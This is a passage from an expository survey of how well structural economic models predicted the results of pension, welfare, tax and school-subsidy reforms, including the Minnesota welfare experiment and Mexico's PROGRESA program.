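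Lumsdaine and colleagues had already simulated starting Social Security benefits at 65, with no option of claiming from 62, and their models disagreed about the effect. Dynamic programming with Gumbel errors predicted that retirements at 62 would fall by 34%, compared with 15% for the version with normal errors and 17% for the option value rule. All three had predicted the effects of the bonus reasonably well, so a government could not have used that test to choose among their Social Security predictions.

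The inputs mattered even more than the choice of model. When the researchers left the company pension out of the data and refitted the version with normal errors, the predicted fall at 62 grew from 15% to 72%. Many earlier studies of Social Security had no data on company pensions.

### A second company

The follow-up study repeated the test at another firm, which made a similar offer in the first two months of 1983. Workers aged 55 and over with at least 21 years of service got the best terms. For example, a 59-year-old with 28 years of service could leave with a full pension instead of 70% of it. Departure rates rose to between three and five times their 1982 level.

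This time the option value rule fitted the men's 1982 departures much better than dynamic programming did (a chi-square of 28 against 64), but it predicted their response to the offer less well (74 against 50). The researchers at first ignored the company's special pension terms for people hired before 1951. When they gave these men their actual terms and refitted the model, its misfit in the offer period fell from 79 to 38.

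James Smith, an economist at RAND, pointed out in a comment on the 1994 study that companies make these offers when they are shrinking. Employees may leave because they expect layoffs or poor raises, so a model that attributes every departure to the bonus may predict accurately despite having the cause wrong. Sylvester Schieber of the Wyatt Company, a consulting firm, noted in a comment on the 1992 study that employers need to know which workers will leave as well as how many. He suspected that the best workers often take the bonus and find another job. The researchers had not tested whether their models could identify who would leave, which was also the weak point of the BART forecast.

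### A Dutch reform and beliefs about survival

Public pension reforms last longer than a one-time offer and affect whole generations. In the 1990s, Dutch men with an occupational pension could typically retire at 59 or later with 85% of their final earnings, with no reduction for starting early. A reform in the early 2000s cut the pension of those born in 1950 or later by 6% for each year they claimed before 65 and raised it by 7% for each year they waited past 65.

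In *Evaluating the accuracy of counterfactuals*, Jochem de Bresser (2024) fit a model of work, pension claiming and saving to survey data from 1993 to 2001. De Bresser then used the model to predict behavior under the new rules and compared the predictions with data from 2006 to 2016.

A man's decision to retire depends partly on how long he expects to live, so the study compared three ways of modeling that belief. The first combined official life tables with health data, the second used the average survival chances that men reported in the survey, and the third gave each man his own expectations based on his answers. All three versions fitted the 1990s data about equally well. The figures below come from de Bresser's published table of retirement ages.

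| Source of survival beliefs | Average retirement age, old rules | Average retirement age, new rules | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life tables | 60.7 | 65.9 | 5.2 |
| Average survey answer | 60.9 | 65.1 | 4.2 |
| Each man's own answers | 61.0 | 63.7 | 2.7 |
| Actual | 61.2 | 63.8 | 2.6 |

The life-table version overstated the rise by 2.6 years, the same size of error as a forecast of no change. The version with individual beliefs predicted the rise almost exactly.

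The improvement came from the estimated preferences. Differences in life expectancy contributed little directly, because men who expected to live longer retired at about the same age as those who didn't. In de Bresser's 2020 draft, whose numbers differ slightly from the published ones, the life-table version had a discount factor of 1.05, which means that men cared more about next year than this one. With individual beliefs, the factor was a more plausible 0.96. The draft also combined individual beliefs with the preferences estimated under average beliefs, and the predicted retirement age under the new rules rose from 63.5 to 65.6. The wrong assumption about men's expectations had distorted the estimates of their preferences, and this error became visible only when the rules changed.

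The near-perfect result deserves some caution because it is the best of three forecasts and the outcome was already known. For men who had not yet retired, the "actual" figure uses the age at which they expected to retire. The forecasts also depended on details of the model. The predicted rise under average beliefs was 5.0 years in the draft and 4.2 in the published article.

### People who do not know the rules

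De Bresser's model assumes that workers understand their pensions, but British evidence suggests that many do not. Starting in 2010, the government gradually raised women's state pension age from 60. Hentall-MacCuish (2026), in *Costly attention and retirement*, studied the change using survey data on 7,165 women from 2002 to 2015. Among affected women who were two to four years from their pension age, 59% were wrong about that age by more than a year.

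Reaching the pension age raised the chance that a working woman had stopped working by her next interview by 12.3 percentage points, which a standard model with fully informed workers has trouble explaining. Women could claim the pension and keep working, and Parliament had passed the reform 15 years before it took effect, so women with savings could plan ahead and stop whenever they liked. Only women without savings should have had to wait for the pension. Yet among women in the wealthier half of households, with savings of more than £28,500, the rise was still 8.8 points.

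Hentall-MacCuish proposes that learning the pension rules takes effort and that people put it off. A woman who is unsure when her pension will start may keep working as a precaution. When the pension arrives, the uncertainty ends and she can afford to stop. The study estimated the cost of learning from changes in women's beliefs over time, then checked whether the model reproduced their response to the pension age, which it had not been fitted to. Among wealthier women, the model explained 51% of the response that the standard model had missed. Another version explained all of it, but Hentall-MacCuish chose that version's cost of learning to match the response, so the match does not test the model. The estimated cost is small, with the average household willing to pay between £11 and £31 to learn its current pension age.

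People can also hold mistaken beliefs about penalties or future reforms. Blesch and Veltri (2025), in *Life-Cycle Responses to Pension Reform*, surveyed Germans about their pensions and built the answers into a model of work and saving. In that model, people are unsure how the official retirement age will change and greatly overestimate the penalty for retiring early. A researcher who assumed that people knew the true penalty would see them keep working even though the penalty for leaving was modest, and might conclude that they liked their jobs.

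Other errors come from neither preferences nor beliefs. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) kept its utility parameters fixed and updated only the benefit rules, wages and starting population from year to year. Its forecasts of the employment rate were close in 2018 and 2019, far off in the pandemic year of 2020, and too high from 2021 to 2023. According to the paper, the forecasts for those later years may have been too high because the model made it too easy to find a job.

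### The pull of 65

Some people may retire at 65 simply because they think of it as the age to retire. In the 1980 data from the first company, 17 of the 20 men aged 65 left during the year, while the option value rule predicted about 7. Lumsdaine and colleagues called this an "age-65 retirement effect" unrelated to earnings or benefits. The effect also appeared at the second company, where 64% of 65-year-olds left but dynamic programming predicted 28%.

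Rust suspected that retirements peaked at 65 because Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance program, at that age. The follow-up study had added Medicare's average payout to retirement income, which made the prediction slightly worse. Rust objected that the average understates what insurance is worth to someone who fears a ruinous medical bill. Rust and Christopher Phelan built a model that included the risk of very large bills, and it reproduced the peak at 65.

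While the full Social Security age and the Medicare age were both 65, retirement data could not easily separate these explanations. The United States then began raising the full Social Security age but left the Medicare age at 65. Behaghel and Blau, whose 2012 study Hentall-MacCuish cites, found that part of the peak moved with the Social Security age, which Medicare cannot explain. Mastrobuoni found in 2009 that the reform changed retirement by more than standard models predicted.

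Many economists now explain such results by reference dependence: people judge their retirement against a benchmark age, such as the official pension age, and dislike falling short of it. Mistaken beliefs about the rules could produce a similar peak. If British women stop working at the pension age partly because they learned the rules late, Hentall-MacCuish estimates that letters telling them their pension age earlier could make an increase in that age up to 15% more effective at raising employment. The letters would do much less if women stop then because they see it as the normal age to retire.

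The bonuses at the two American companies could not help settle this, because they changed what people would gain by leaving but not the official retirement ages. A model could predict the response to such a bonus well and still underestimate the effect of raising the pension age from 65 to 67, if the increase also changes what people consider the normal retirement age.

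## Labor-supply models and welfare and tax reforms

Governments use labor-supply models to estimate what a new tax or benefit will cost, because the cost depends on how many people change their working hours. The most common kind works like the BART model, except that people choose their weekly hours of work instead of how to travel there. Choi (2012), in *Evaluating a Structural Model of Labor Supply and Welfare Participation*, tested six versions against a welfare experiment in Minnesota. Three fitted the existing data almost perfectly. All six badly underestimated how many more women would receive welfare under the new rules, and the version with the best fit made the largest error in predicting hours.

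### Letting welfare recipients keep more of their earnings

In the mid-1990s the main American cash benefit for poor families was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). A mother who had been on AFDC for more than a few months could earn a small amount without losing any benefit, but then lost a dollar of benefit for every further dollar she earned. Minnesota randomly assigned some families to a new program that withdrew only 62 cents per dollar, while others stayed on AFDC. Choi studied 753 single mothers under the old rules and 556 under the new ones, using a survey from about three years after they entered the experiment.

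The table applies the two benefit formulas to a family whose maximum benefit is $700 a month, ignoring taxes, tax credits and food stamps.

| Monthly earnings | Total income, old rules | Total income, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $700 | $700 |
| $400 | $790 | $992 |
| $800 | $800 | $1,144 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,296 |

A mother without a job who starts earning $400 gains $292 under the new rules, compared with $90 under the old ones, so she has a better reason to work. Economists call this a wage effect because the reform changes how much an extra hour of work pays.

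The same reform gives a mother who already earns $1,200 two reasons to work less. She receives $96 without changing her hours, and people with more income tend to take more time off (the income effect). She also keeps only 38 cents of an extra dollar instead of all of it (the wage effect), so cutting her earnings to $800 now costs her $152 rather than $400. For a mother who earns $400, the two effects conflict because she is $202 better off but also keeps more of any extra earnings.

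Average hours could therefore rise or fall, depending on how many women are in each position and how they weigh money against time, which the model is supposed to estimate.

### Six models and their forecasts

Choi's models let each woman choose among nine levels of work, from 0 to 80 hours a week, with or without welfare. The value of an option is

$$U=\beta_c c+\beta_h h+\alpha_c c^2+\alpha_h h^2+\alpha_{ch}\,ch+\varphi p$$

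Here *c* is income after taxes and benefits, *h* is hours of work, and *p* is 1 if she claims welfare and 0 if she doesn't. The weight φ, normally negative, represents the stigma and trouble of claiming. The basic version is an ordinary logit. Choi also fitted a mixed logit, in which tastes for work and welfare vary across women, and a second mixed logit in which the two tastes can be correlated. Choi fitted all three models with and without a fixed cost of work, such as childcare or commuting, that a woman pays however few hours she works.

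Choi estimated all the weights from the women on the old rules, then calculated what the same women would do under the new rules. The misfit column gives the chi-square statistic for the old rules, and a value above 14 means the model fails the usual statistical test. The other columns give changes caused by the reform.

| | Misfit, old rules | Share on welfare (points) | Weekly hours | Weekly cost to government, per woman |
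|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | – | +22.6 | −2.3 | +$33.60 |
| No one changes her hours | – | +24.3 | 0 | +$16.70 |
| Logit | 353 | +12.5 | −0.1 | +$23.20 |
| Logit, fixed costs | 2.9 | +9.0 | +1.5 | +$7.60 |
| Mixed logit | 199 | +5.5 | 0.0 | +$6.70 |
| Mixed logit, fixed costs | 1.7 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +$2.30 |
| Correlated tastes | 184 | −3.5 | −0.2 | −$5.50 |
| Correlated tastes, fixed costs | 1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | −$0.60 |

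The program raised the government's net cost by half, but a state that relied on the best-fitting model (bottom row) would have expected it to pay for itself.

The second row is a baseline forecast that uses no estimated preferences. It assumes that every woman keeps her current hours and that all the women who become eligible at their current earnings claim the benefit. This forecast predicted the rise in welfare receipt better than any of the models. It missed half of the rise in cost, partly because women cut their hours, and only the basic logit predicted that rise more accurately.

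The prediction errors for hours are less clear-cut than those for welfare. The measured fall was 2.3 hours, with a standard error of 1.1. The three models without fixed costs predicted almost no change, about two standard errors away, so chance could nearly explain the gap. The models with fixed costs predicted a rise of 1.5 to 3 hours, which is much too far from the measured fall for chance to explain.

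The measured effects may also be slightly inaccurate. By design, the group on the new rules contained too few first-time welfare applicants, and Choi had not yet corrected for this in the 2012 version. If first-time applicants leave welfare sooner than others, the imbalance would exaggerate both the rise in welfare receipt and the fall in hours. The imbalance seems unlikely to explain errors this large. Todd and Wolpin report the same conclusion from the version published in 2018.

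### What the fixed costs were standing in for

Adding fixed costs improved the fit because few of the women worked part time. Without fixed costs, the basic logit predicted 76% employment, when the actual rate was 60%, and predicted short weeks for many of the extra workers. A large fixed cost makes a short week hardly worth working, so including it removes these part-time workers from the prediction.

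But the estimated cost was implausibly high, at between $678 and $757 a week, about twice what the working women earned. To explain why anyone took a job at that cost, the simplest version with fixed costs also implied that women liked working more hours, up to nearly full time.

Part-time workers may also be scarce because few employers offer part-time jobs, even if more women would prefer them. *Validation of the Discrete Choice Labor Supply Model* (Thoresen and Vattø, 2015) describes a model that accounts for this by weighting each number of hours by how many jobs offer it. A fixed cost can reproduce the same pattern of hours, but it treats a limit on the available jobs as part of women's preferences. The forecast then goes wrong when the financial reward for working changes and the available jobs don't. The Minnesota data can't show that this happened, but the models with fixed costs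 predicted that women's employment would rise by 6 to 10 percentage points. Measured employment fell by 3 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

### Predicting a level and predicting a change

A model can mispredict the level of employment and still accurately predict how a reform changes it. The mixed logit without fixed costs overstated employment by 6 percentage points under the old rules and by 8 under the new ones. These errors mostly cancel in the predicted change, so its forecast of no change in employment was close to the measured fall of 3 points. The logit with fixed costs matched employment under the old rules exactly but predicted a rise of 6 points.

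A model can also predict total cost accurately but get the change in cost wrong. When Choi applied the basic logit to the women on the new rules, it predicted a weekly cost of $99.96 per woman, almost exactly the actual $100.47, but it understated the increase in cost by nearly a third. The total was still close because the model predicted slightly too high a cost under the old rules, and because the women on the new rules happened to have more children (an average of 2.1, compared with 1.9), which entitled them to larger benefits.

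Most policy questions are about how much a policy changes behavior, so the experiment's control group is useful even after the researcher has used it to estimate the model. Without it, nobody could tell whether the model predicted the total accurately because its estimated preferences were accurate or because its errors offset each other.

### Who claims a benefit

The models' largest mistake in Minnesota was to predict that many newly eligible working women would refuse help. These women had earned too much for AFDC, but many of them qualified for some help under the new rules. Nearly all who became eligible seem to have claimed it, since the baseline built on that assumption came within two points of the measured rise.

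The estimate of stigma may have been too high because the models assume that the women had no income besides earnings and welfare. Choi's data on other sources were too incomplete to use. In the control group, 13% of the women had neither a job nor welfare, so in the models they had no income at all, and only a strong dislike of welfare or a large random term can explain their choice. Some of them may have been living on a partner's wages, which could also have made them ineligible for the welfare that the models treat them as having turned down.

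Claiming may also have been easier under the new program. All the women had applied for welfare when they entered the experiment. Someone who then found a job would usually have lost AFDC, but under the new rules she could stay enrolled and receive a smaller payment. Choi's models treat each week as a new choice and don't account for whether a woman is already enrolled.

Vermont ran a similar experiment with a milder reform, withdrawing 75 cents of benefits per dollar earned, and Choi applied the preferences estimated for Minnesota to the women there. The baseline predicted that welfare receipt would rise by 8.7 percentage points, and five of the six models predicted a rise of between 1.7 and 3.5 points, but measured receipt fell by 3.3 points. The models therefore overstated women's reluctance to claim welfare in Minnesota and, if anything, understated it in Vermont, so no single value of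 φ would have fixed both forecasts. One difference between the states was that Minnesota merged food stamps into its cash payment while Vermont kept them separate.

The Vermont experiment was too small, or the reform too mild, to test the models well. None of the measured effects for the whole sample was distinguishable from zero, and the forecasts for welfare receipt and hours were all within about two standard errors of the measurements. Choi counts Vermont as an even worse failure because the errors are larger as a percentage of the measured effects, but this comparison is too harsh, since even a small error is a large percentage of an effect close to zero.

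An experiment in Connecticut suggests why average hours are hard to predict. Kline and Tartari (2015), in *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, assumed only that women choose consistently, without specifying a formula for utility. This assumption rules out some changes in behavior and puts upper and lower limits on how common the others are. They found that the reform led many women to start work and some others to reduce their earnings so that they could receive assistance. A modest error in predicting either response can change the sign of the predicted change in average hours.

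### An earnings supplement in two Canadian provinces

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project gave single parents on long-term welfare a much stronger reason to work. Those who found a full-time job within a year and left welfare received half the difference between their earnings and a benchmark, for up to three years. The benchmark was $37,000 in British Columbia, so someone earning $15,000 there received another $11,000.

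Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith used the experiment to test a model of job search. In the model, people on welfare accept any job they are offered but choose how hard to look for one. They chose the model's parameters to match single mothers in the control group and other published data, then predicted how quickly mothers offered the supplement would leave welfare for work.

The forecast was accurate in British Columbia. In a second experiment, new welfare recipients learned that they would qualify for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year. The model predicted that this would raise the share still on welfare after 12 months by 4.3 percentage points, close to the measured rise of 3.9. In New Brunswick, however, the predicted effect on leaving welfare was 2.5 to 2.8 times the measured one.

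The control group could not have warned the researchers. Suppose that searching with effort *p* costs $c\,p^{z}$, where *c* sets how unpleasant searching is and *z* how steeply the cost rises with effort. A person searches until a little more effort costs as much as it is expected to bring in:

$$c\,z\,p^{\,z-1}=B$$

where *B* is the gain from finding a job multiplied by the chance that extra effort leads to one. The control group reveals only one number, the rate at which people leave welfare for work. For any *z*, the researcher can find a *c* that reproduces it. But if the supplement doubles *B*, effort grows by a factor of $2^{1/(z-1)}$. That is about 2.3 when *z* is 1.85, the value the researchers borrowed from a study of Danish workers, and only 1.4 when *z* is 3. (The full model is more complicated, since the value of a job also depends on what happens later.)

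*z* had to be much higher to match New Brunswick than to match British Columbia. People in New Brunswick could have found it harder to step up their search, or searching harder could have been less likely to produce a job. The second explanation concerns the local labor market rather than preferences, but the model uses *z* to represent both. Todd and Wolpin also suggest that local labor markets help explain why Choi's forecasts did not carry over from Minnesota to Vermont. Differences between local labor markets can't explain the failure within Minnesota, because women on the old and new rules were looking for work in the same places.

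The experiment tested only how a few thousand people would respond when everyone around them carried on as before. An early version of the study, *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* by Lise, Seitz and Smith, also simulated offering the supplement to all eligible recipients, which could change wages and other people's chances of finding work. These feedback effects reversed the conclusion the experiment had suggested about whether the program's benefits exceeded its costs. The good forecast in British Columbia supports the model's account of individual responses, but it is not evidence for these wider effects.

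### Quebec and Texas

Until 1989, Quebec paid much lower welfare benefits to people under 30 than to older people in the same circumstances. A reform that year raised the younger group's average monthly benefit from $185 to $507. Hansen and Liu (2015), as described by Todd and Wolpin, fitted a model to data on single men from the 1986 census. Like Choi's model, it had a small set of possible working hours and a stigma cost for claiming welfare. They checked its forecast against an estimate obtained by comparing men just under 30 with men just over 30.

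The model predicted the fall in employment and the rise in welfare receipt. The effects were largest among men with low incomes, whose employment fell by 4.5% while their use of welfare rose by 4.9%. The direction of these changes was easy to guess because the benefit for people without work nearly tripled. Quebec was also an easier test than Minnesota for two reasons. The reform mostly gave people more money for not working, so the income and wage effects did not conflict. The province had also already been paying the higher rate to people over 30, so the reform extended an existing benefit to new recipients.

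Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, looked for a way to test forecasts of the effects of large policy changes without waiting for such a change. They fitted a dynamic discrete choice model of women's work, childbearing and welfare use to data from several American states, then used it to predict behavior in Texas. They had held out Texas because its benefits were far less generous than those in the other states, so the predictions tested the model on a policy outside the range it had been fitted to.

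They concluded that the model's forecasts for Texas were plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model. But plausibility is a looser standard than the ones Choi applied, and Texans may differ from people in other states in ways that affect work and family.

### Tests against tax reforms

Economists began comparing labor-supply models with experiments in the 1970s, when the United States and Canada tried out a negative income tax, which guarantees every family a minimum income and withdraws part of it as the family earns more. Hum and Simpson review five of these experiments in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income*. Todd and Wolpin cite a 1987 survey by Gary Burtless, which found that hours responded somewhat more strongly to tax rates in models fitted to non-experimental data than in the experiments. Forecasts from those models would therefore have exaggerated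 how much people would cut their hours. The experiments also had design problems, and researchers did not assume that the experiments were right and the models wrong. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, nobody fitted a model to one group in these experiments and used it to predict the other group's behavior.

More recently, Thoresen and Vattø of Statistics Norway tested a model that the Norwegian government uses. They compared its predictions with the change in wage earners' hours after a 2006 reform that cut the top tax rates. They expressed both as elasticities, the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in the share of an extra krone that a worker keeps. For example, cutting a tax rate from 50% to 45% raises that share from 50% to 55%, a 10% increase, so with an elasticity of 0.1 people would work 1% more.

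Thoresen and Vattø conclude that the model performs well. They also tested its assumption that each person's hourly wage stays fixed, since a tax cut might lead people to seek better-paid work instead of longer hours. They had data on both hours and earnings, so they could compare the two responses. If earnings had responded much more than hours, a model of hours alone would have missed part of the effect.

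A tax reform does not assign people to groups at random, as an experiment does. The Norwegian benchmark compares people whose taxes changed a lot with people whose taxes changed little, and their earnings may have been growing at different rates anyway. Agostinelli, Borghesan and Sorrenti (2020), in *Welfare, Workfare and Labor Supply*, raise a similar concern about American studies of the 1990s, when the government expanded a tax credit for low-paid workers and reformed welfare at the same time. If single mothers' employment rose faster than other women's in those years, the difference reflects both policies. A model that correctly predicted the effect of the tax credit alone would appear to fail against this benchmark.

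Agostinelli and colleagues fitted a model of work and benefits to their own estimates of the reforms' effects. Blundell, Costa Dias, Meghir and Shaw also used reforms, including the growth of British tax credits, to estimate their 2016 model of women's work, education and saving. Using reforms this way is sensible because they show responses that are hard to see when rules stay the same, but a reform used to estimate preferences can't also be an independent test of them.

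A model that has passed such a test may become inaccurate later. *Explaining the declining labor supply responsiveness of married women* (2024), a presentation from Statistics Norway, uses a model of the same type to investigate why married women's hours have become less responsive. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have moved closer to full-time work, leaving less room to add hours. In either case, a government using the old estimates would overestimate the response to a tax cut.

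## School subsidies in rural Mexico: the PROGRESA experiment

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The effect of the program, PROGRESA, was harder to forecast than that of a tax cut or a pension bonus. Public schools charged no tuition, and no family had received money for a child's attendance, so researchers could not directly observe how attendance responds to its price. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin instead forecast the effect from how parents' decisions varied with what their children could earn.

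### Payments for attendance in 506 villages

Payments began in third grade and rose as children got older and could earn more by working. In late 1998 a family received 70 pesos a month (about $7) for a third grader and 135 for a sixth grader. In ninth grade the payment was 225 pesos for a boy and 255 for a girl, because girls were less likely to attend secondary school. The money went to mothers, provided the child attended at least 85% of school days. Together with a smaller payment for nutrition, the grants added about a quarter to the average family's income.

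The government could not start everywhere at once, so it used the delay to run an experiment. It chose 506 villages and randomly selected 320 to start in 1998, leaving the other 186 as a control group that joined about two years later. Surveyors interviewed every household in these villages. In their review of the research, Todd and Wolpin report that after one year the program had raised attendance by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on children's age and sex. It had little effect on younger children, nearly all of whom already went to primary school.

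### What a child's wage reveals

Sending a child to school costs a family the money the child could have earned. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, explain with a simple case why this cost can stand in for a price. Suppose parents value a month of schooling at α pesos, plus a random amount that varies across families with standard deviation σ. If the child could earn *w* pesos a month, the probability that the parents choose school is

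$$P(\text{school})=\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha-w}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A grant of *b* pesos for attendance replaces *w* with *w* − *b*, because a family that chooses work now loses the grant.

If α is 850 and σ is 600, for example, a child who could earn 550 pesos goes to school with probability 69%. A grant of 200 pesos raises this to 80%, the same as for a child who could earn only 350 pesos and has no grant. A researcher who observes families facing different wages can therefore estimate α and σ, and calculate the effect of any grant, without observing anyone who received one.

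The full model is a dynamic discrete choice model in which a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The parents value what the family can spend, the number of children they have, how much schooling the children have completed, and the help of children at home. They dislike sending a child to a distant secondary school or sending one who has fallen behind. They cannot save or borrow. The model allows for three types of family with different tastes and incomes.

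The forecast depends on children's wages varying for reasons unrelated to how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin assume that distance from a city affects what children can earn but not how parents value children's time at home. If parents near cities also care more about education, their children will stay in school despite higher wages, and the model will underestimate the effect of money.

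The wage data were also sparse. Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, and the paper's comparison of actual and predicted wages uses just 163 observations. The other children's potential earnings must be inferred from the model. In the estimated model, the average job offer paid only about a third as much as the jobs that children accepted.

### Predicted and measured attendance

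Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to families in the control villages and to families in the program villages before payments began. They kept the program villages' behavior under the program as a holdout sample. To avoid modeling farm work, they studied only families that sold no crops. They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, but the figures here come from the 2003 version and may differ from the published ones.

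The model closely predicted school attendance in the program villages. Among children aged 12 to 15, it predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys would attend, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%.

The model's predictions of how much the program changed attendance were less accurate, especially for boys. The table gives ranges because the paper predicts the effect for three samples of children and measures the actual effect in three ways. It compares program villages with control villages in 1998, compares program villages before and after the program began, and subtracts the change in control villages from the change in program villages.

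| Rise in attendance, percentage points | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Girls 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Boys 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

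For girls, the model did much better than a forecast of no effect, but for boys that forecast would have been closer on two of the three measures.

As in the Minnesota welfare experiment, the model mispredicted the change even though it predicted the level accurately. Its simulations imply that only about 65% of the boys in the program villages would have attended school without the grants, but 72.5% of boys in the control villages attended.

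The overall averages also hide errors for particular groups. At ages 14 and 15, the predicted attendance rate was off by about 6 percentage points for girls and 4 for boys. The model overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. These children mattered a great deal to the program because they were at high risk of leaving school for good.

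### How exact is the experiment?

Thousands of families took part in the experiment, but Todd and Wolpin's comparison for boys aged 12 to 15 includes only 262 in program villages and 182 in control villages. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the measured difference of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 4 points. Two standard errors on either side gives a range from about −5 to 12 points, which includes zero and all three of the model's predictions. The correct range is probably wider, because children in the same village tend to behave alike.

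The forecast for boys looks better in a larger sample that included farming families. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) measured a rise of 6.6 points for eligible boys aged 12 to 15, with a standard error of 2.7. Todd and Wolpin also note that the effects on boys and girls were similar in the full sample. But farming families may respond differently, so these results do not show that the forecast was right for the families it covered.

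Effects at single ages are even less certain. Attanasio and colleagues compared program and control villages after the program began and found that attendance among 14-year-old boys was 14 percentage points higher in the program villages. Adjusting for differences that existed beforehand reduced the estimate to 8 points. Attendance was also 7 to 8 points higher in the program villages among boys whose families were too well-off to qualify for grants, and the same adjustment removed most of this gap. The villages evidently differed somewhat from the start, despite the random assignment.

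Control families might also have guessed that the program would reach them and kept their children in school to benefit later. That would make the measured effect too small. Neither team found strong evidence of this.

### Forecasts from simpler methods

Todd and Wolpin also made a forecast without specifying a formula for utility, using the matching method from the welfare example. They compared each control family with other control families whose incomes were higher, and whose children could earn less, by the amount of the grant. They measured a child's potential earnings by the local wage for day laborers.

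| Rise in enrollment, percentage points | Predicted by matching | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Girls 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Boys 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The forecast for all boys is close only because an underestimate for younger boys offsets an overestimate for older ones. For girls, the method predicted the pattern correctly but underestimated the size of the response.

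The comparison works only if every child either studies or works for pay. If a child stays at home instead, the family would get no PROGRESA grant for that child, but the matched family has a higher income whatever its child does. This matters most for older girls. At age 15, 44% of girls in Todd and Wolpin's sample were at home and only 16% were working.

About 10% of children also had no match under the actual grants. When Todd and Wolpin tried grants 50% larger, more than a third of girls and more than half of boys had no match.

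Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias (2015) specified a formula for utility but treated each child's schooling as a one-time decision, unaffected by siblings or by the parents' work. A child could attend school, combine school with work, or not attend. Their model needs only one round of survey data. In their literature review, Todd and Wolpin describe the model's forecasts as reliable both for PROGRESA and for a similar program in Ecuador. However, the review is inconsistent about whether Leite, Narayan and Skoufias included families who received grants when they estimated the model. If they did, the accurate forecasts are a weaker test than Todd and Wolpin's.

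### Is a peso of grant worth a peso of wages?

Todd and Wolpin's two methods assume that parents care only about how much money the family has, not where it came from. Attanasio and colleagues wanted to test this assumption, so they estimated their model using both program and control villages. Data from families without grants cannot be used on their own to estimate a separate response to grants. Using both groups also let them estimate preferences from differences in incentives that the government had created at random. However, it meant they could not test the model on a group that was left out of the estimation.

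Their model covers boys aged 10 to 16 and is simpler than Todd and Wolpin's in some ways. Each boy either studies or works, parents do what is best for him, and the number of children is fixed. The model allows past schooling to make further schooling more attractive.

They found that a peso of grant had about four times the weight of a peso of wages in the decision, and a statistical test strongly rejected equal weights. In their simulations, cutting boys' wages by the amount of the average grant raised attendance by only 2.1%, whereas the program raised it by about 5 percentage points.

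Attanasio and colleagues also fitted a version of their model to the control villages alone, giving grants and wages equal weight. This version predicted an average rise of 3.1 points, while the full model predicted 4.7 and the measured rise was 5.0. They conclude that the experiment's data were essential and that their model predicts better than Todd and Wolpin's.

This comparison favors the full model, because the researchers had already fitted it to the behavior it was predicting. Only the control-only version's forecast of 3.1 points is a holdout test. That forecast did not clearly fail, because the measured average has a standard error of 1.8 points. This version looks worse in other respects, because it underestimated the effect at most ages and its forecast fell further after an adjustment for rising child wages.

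Assuming equal weights also cannot by itself explain both teams' errors, because Todd and Wolpin overpredicted the effect on boys while the control-only version, under the same assumption, underpredicted it. The two teams studied different families and ages and measured wages differently. If wages in the data poorly measure what a particular boy could earn, the model will underestimate how much wages matter, which would also make grants appear to have an unusually large effect.

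Wolpin replied in a 2013 book that Attanasio and colleagues had not fully specified the family's decision. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, their model predicts the same behavior as one in which the program has no direct effect on utility, so they did not strictly need both groups to estimate it. A simple example from Attanasio and colleagues shows how grants and wages can have different weights even if the source of the money doesn't matter. Suppose a peso of spending is worth θ when the child works for every 1 it is worth when the child studies. The advantage of school over work is then

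$$(1-\theta)Y+g-\theta w+a$$

where *Y* is the parents' income, *g* the grant, *w* the wage and *a* the unpleasantness of work. If θ is 0.25, a peso of grant counts four times as much as a peso of wages. But a peso of parents' income then counts three times as much as a peso of wages, and a researcher can measure that among families with no grants. Adding the responses to income and wages gives the response to the grant, just as in the matching method.

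This reasoning does not apply if it matters who receives the money. PROGRESA paid mothers, whereas a child's wages might go to the child or to either parent. If mothers are more willing than fathers to spend on education, a grant will affect schooling more than an equal change in wages, and researchers cannot estimate the difference from data on control families.

### More money and a larger share for food

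Angelucci and Attanasio studied how the program changed spending in Mexican cities and found stronger evidence that it matters who receives the money. They used an Engel curve, which describes how food's share of a household's budget changes with its total spending. Poor households usually spend a smaller share on food as they become better off, even though they buy more of it. For example, a household that spends 600 of its 1,000 pesos on food might spend 700 when its budget rises to 1,250, reducing food's share from 60% to 56%.

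The curve, estimated from households without the program and from recipients before it began, had the usual shape, with food's share of spending falling as households grew richer. It therefore predicted that the grants would reduce this share, but the share rose. The curve correctly predicted a rise in the share spent on high-protein foods, though the measured rise was larger than predicted.

An Engel curve assumes that a household has a single set of preferences. Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that husbands and wives bargain over spending, and that paying the wife gave her more influence. The household's apparent preferences would then change with the policy, even if neither spouse's own preferences changed.

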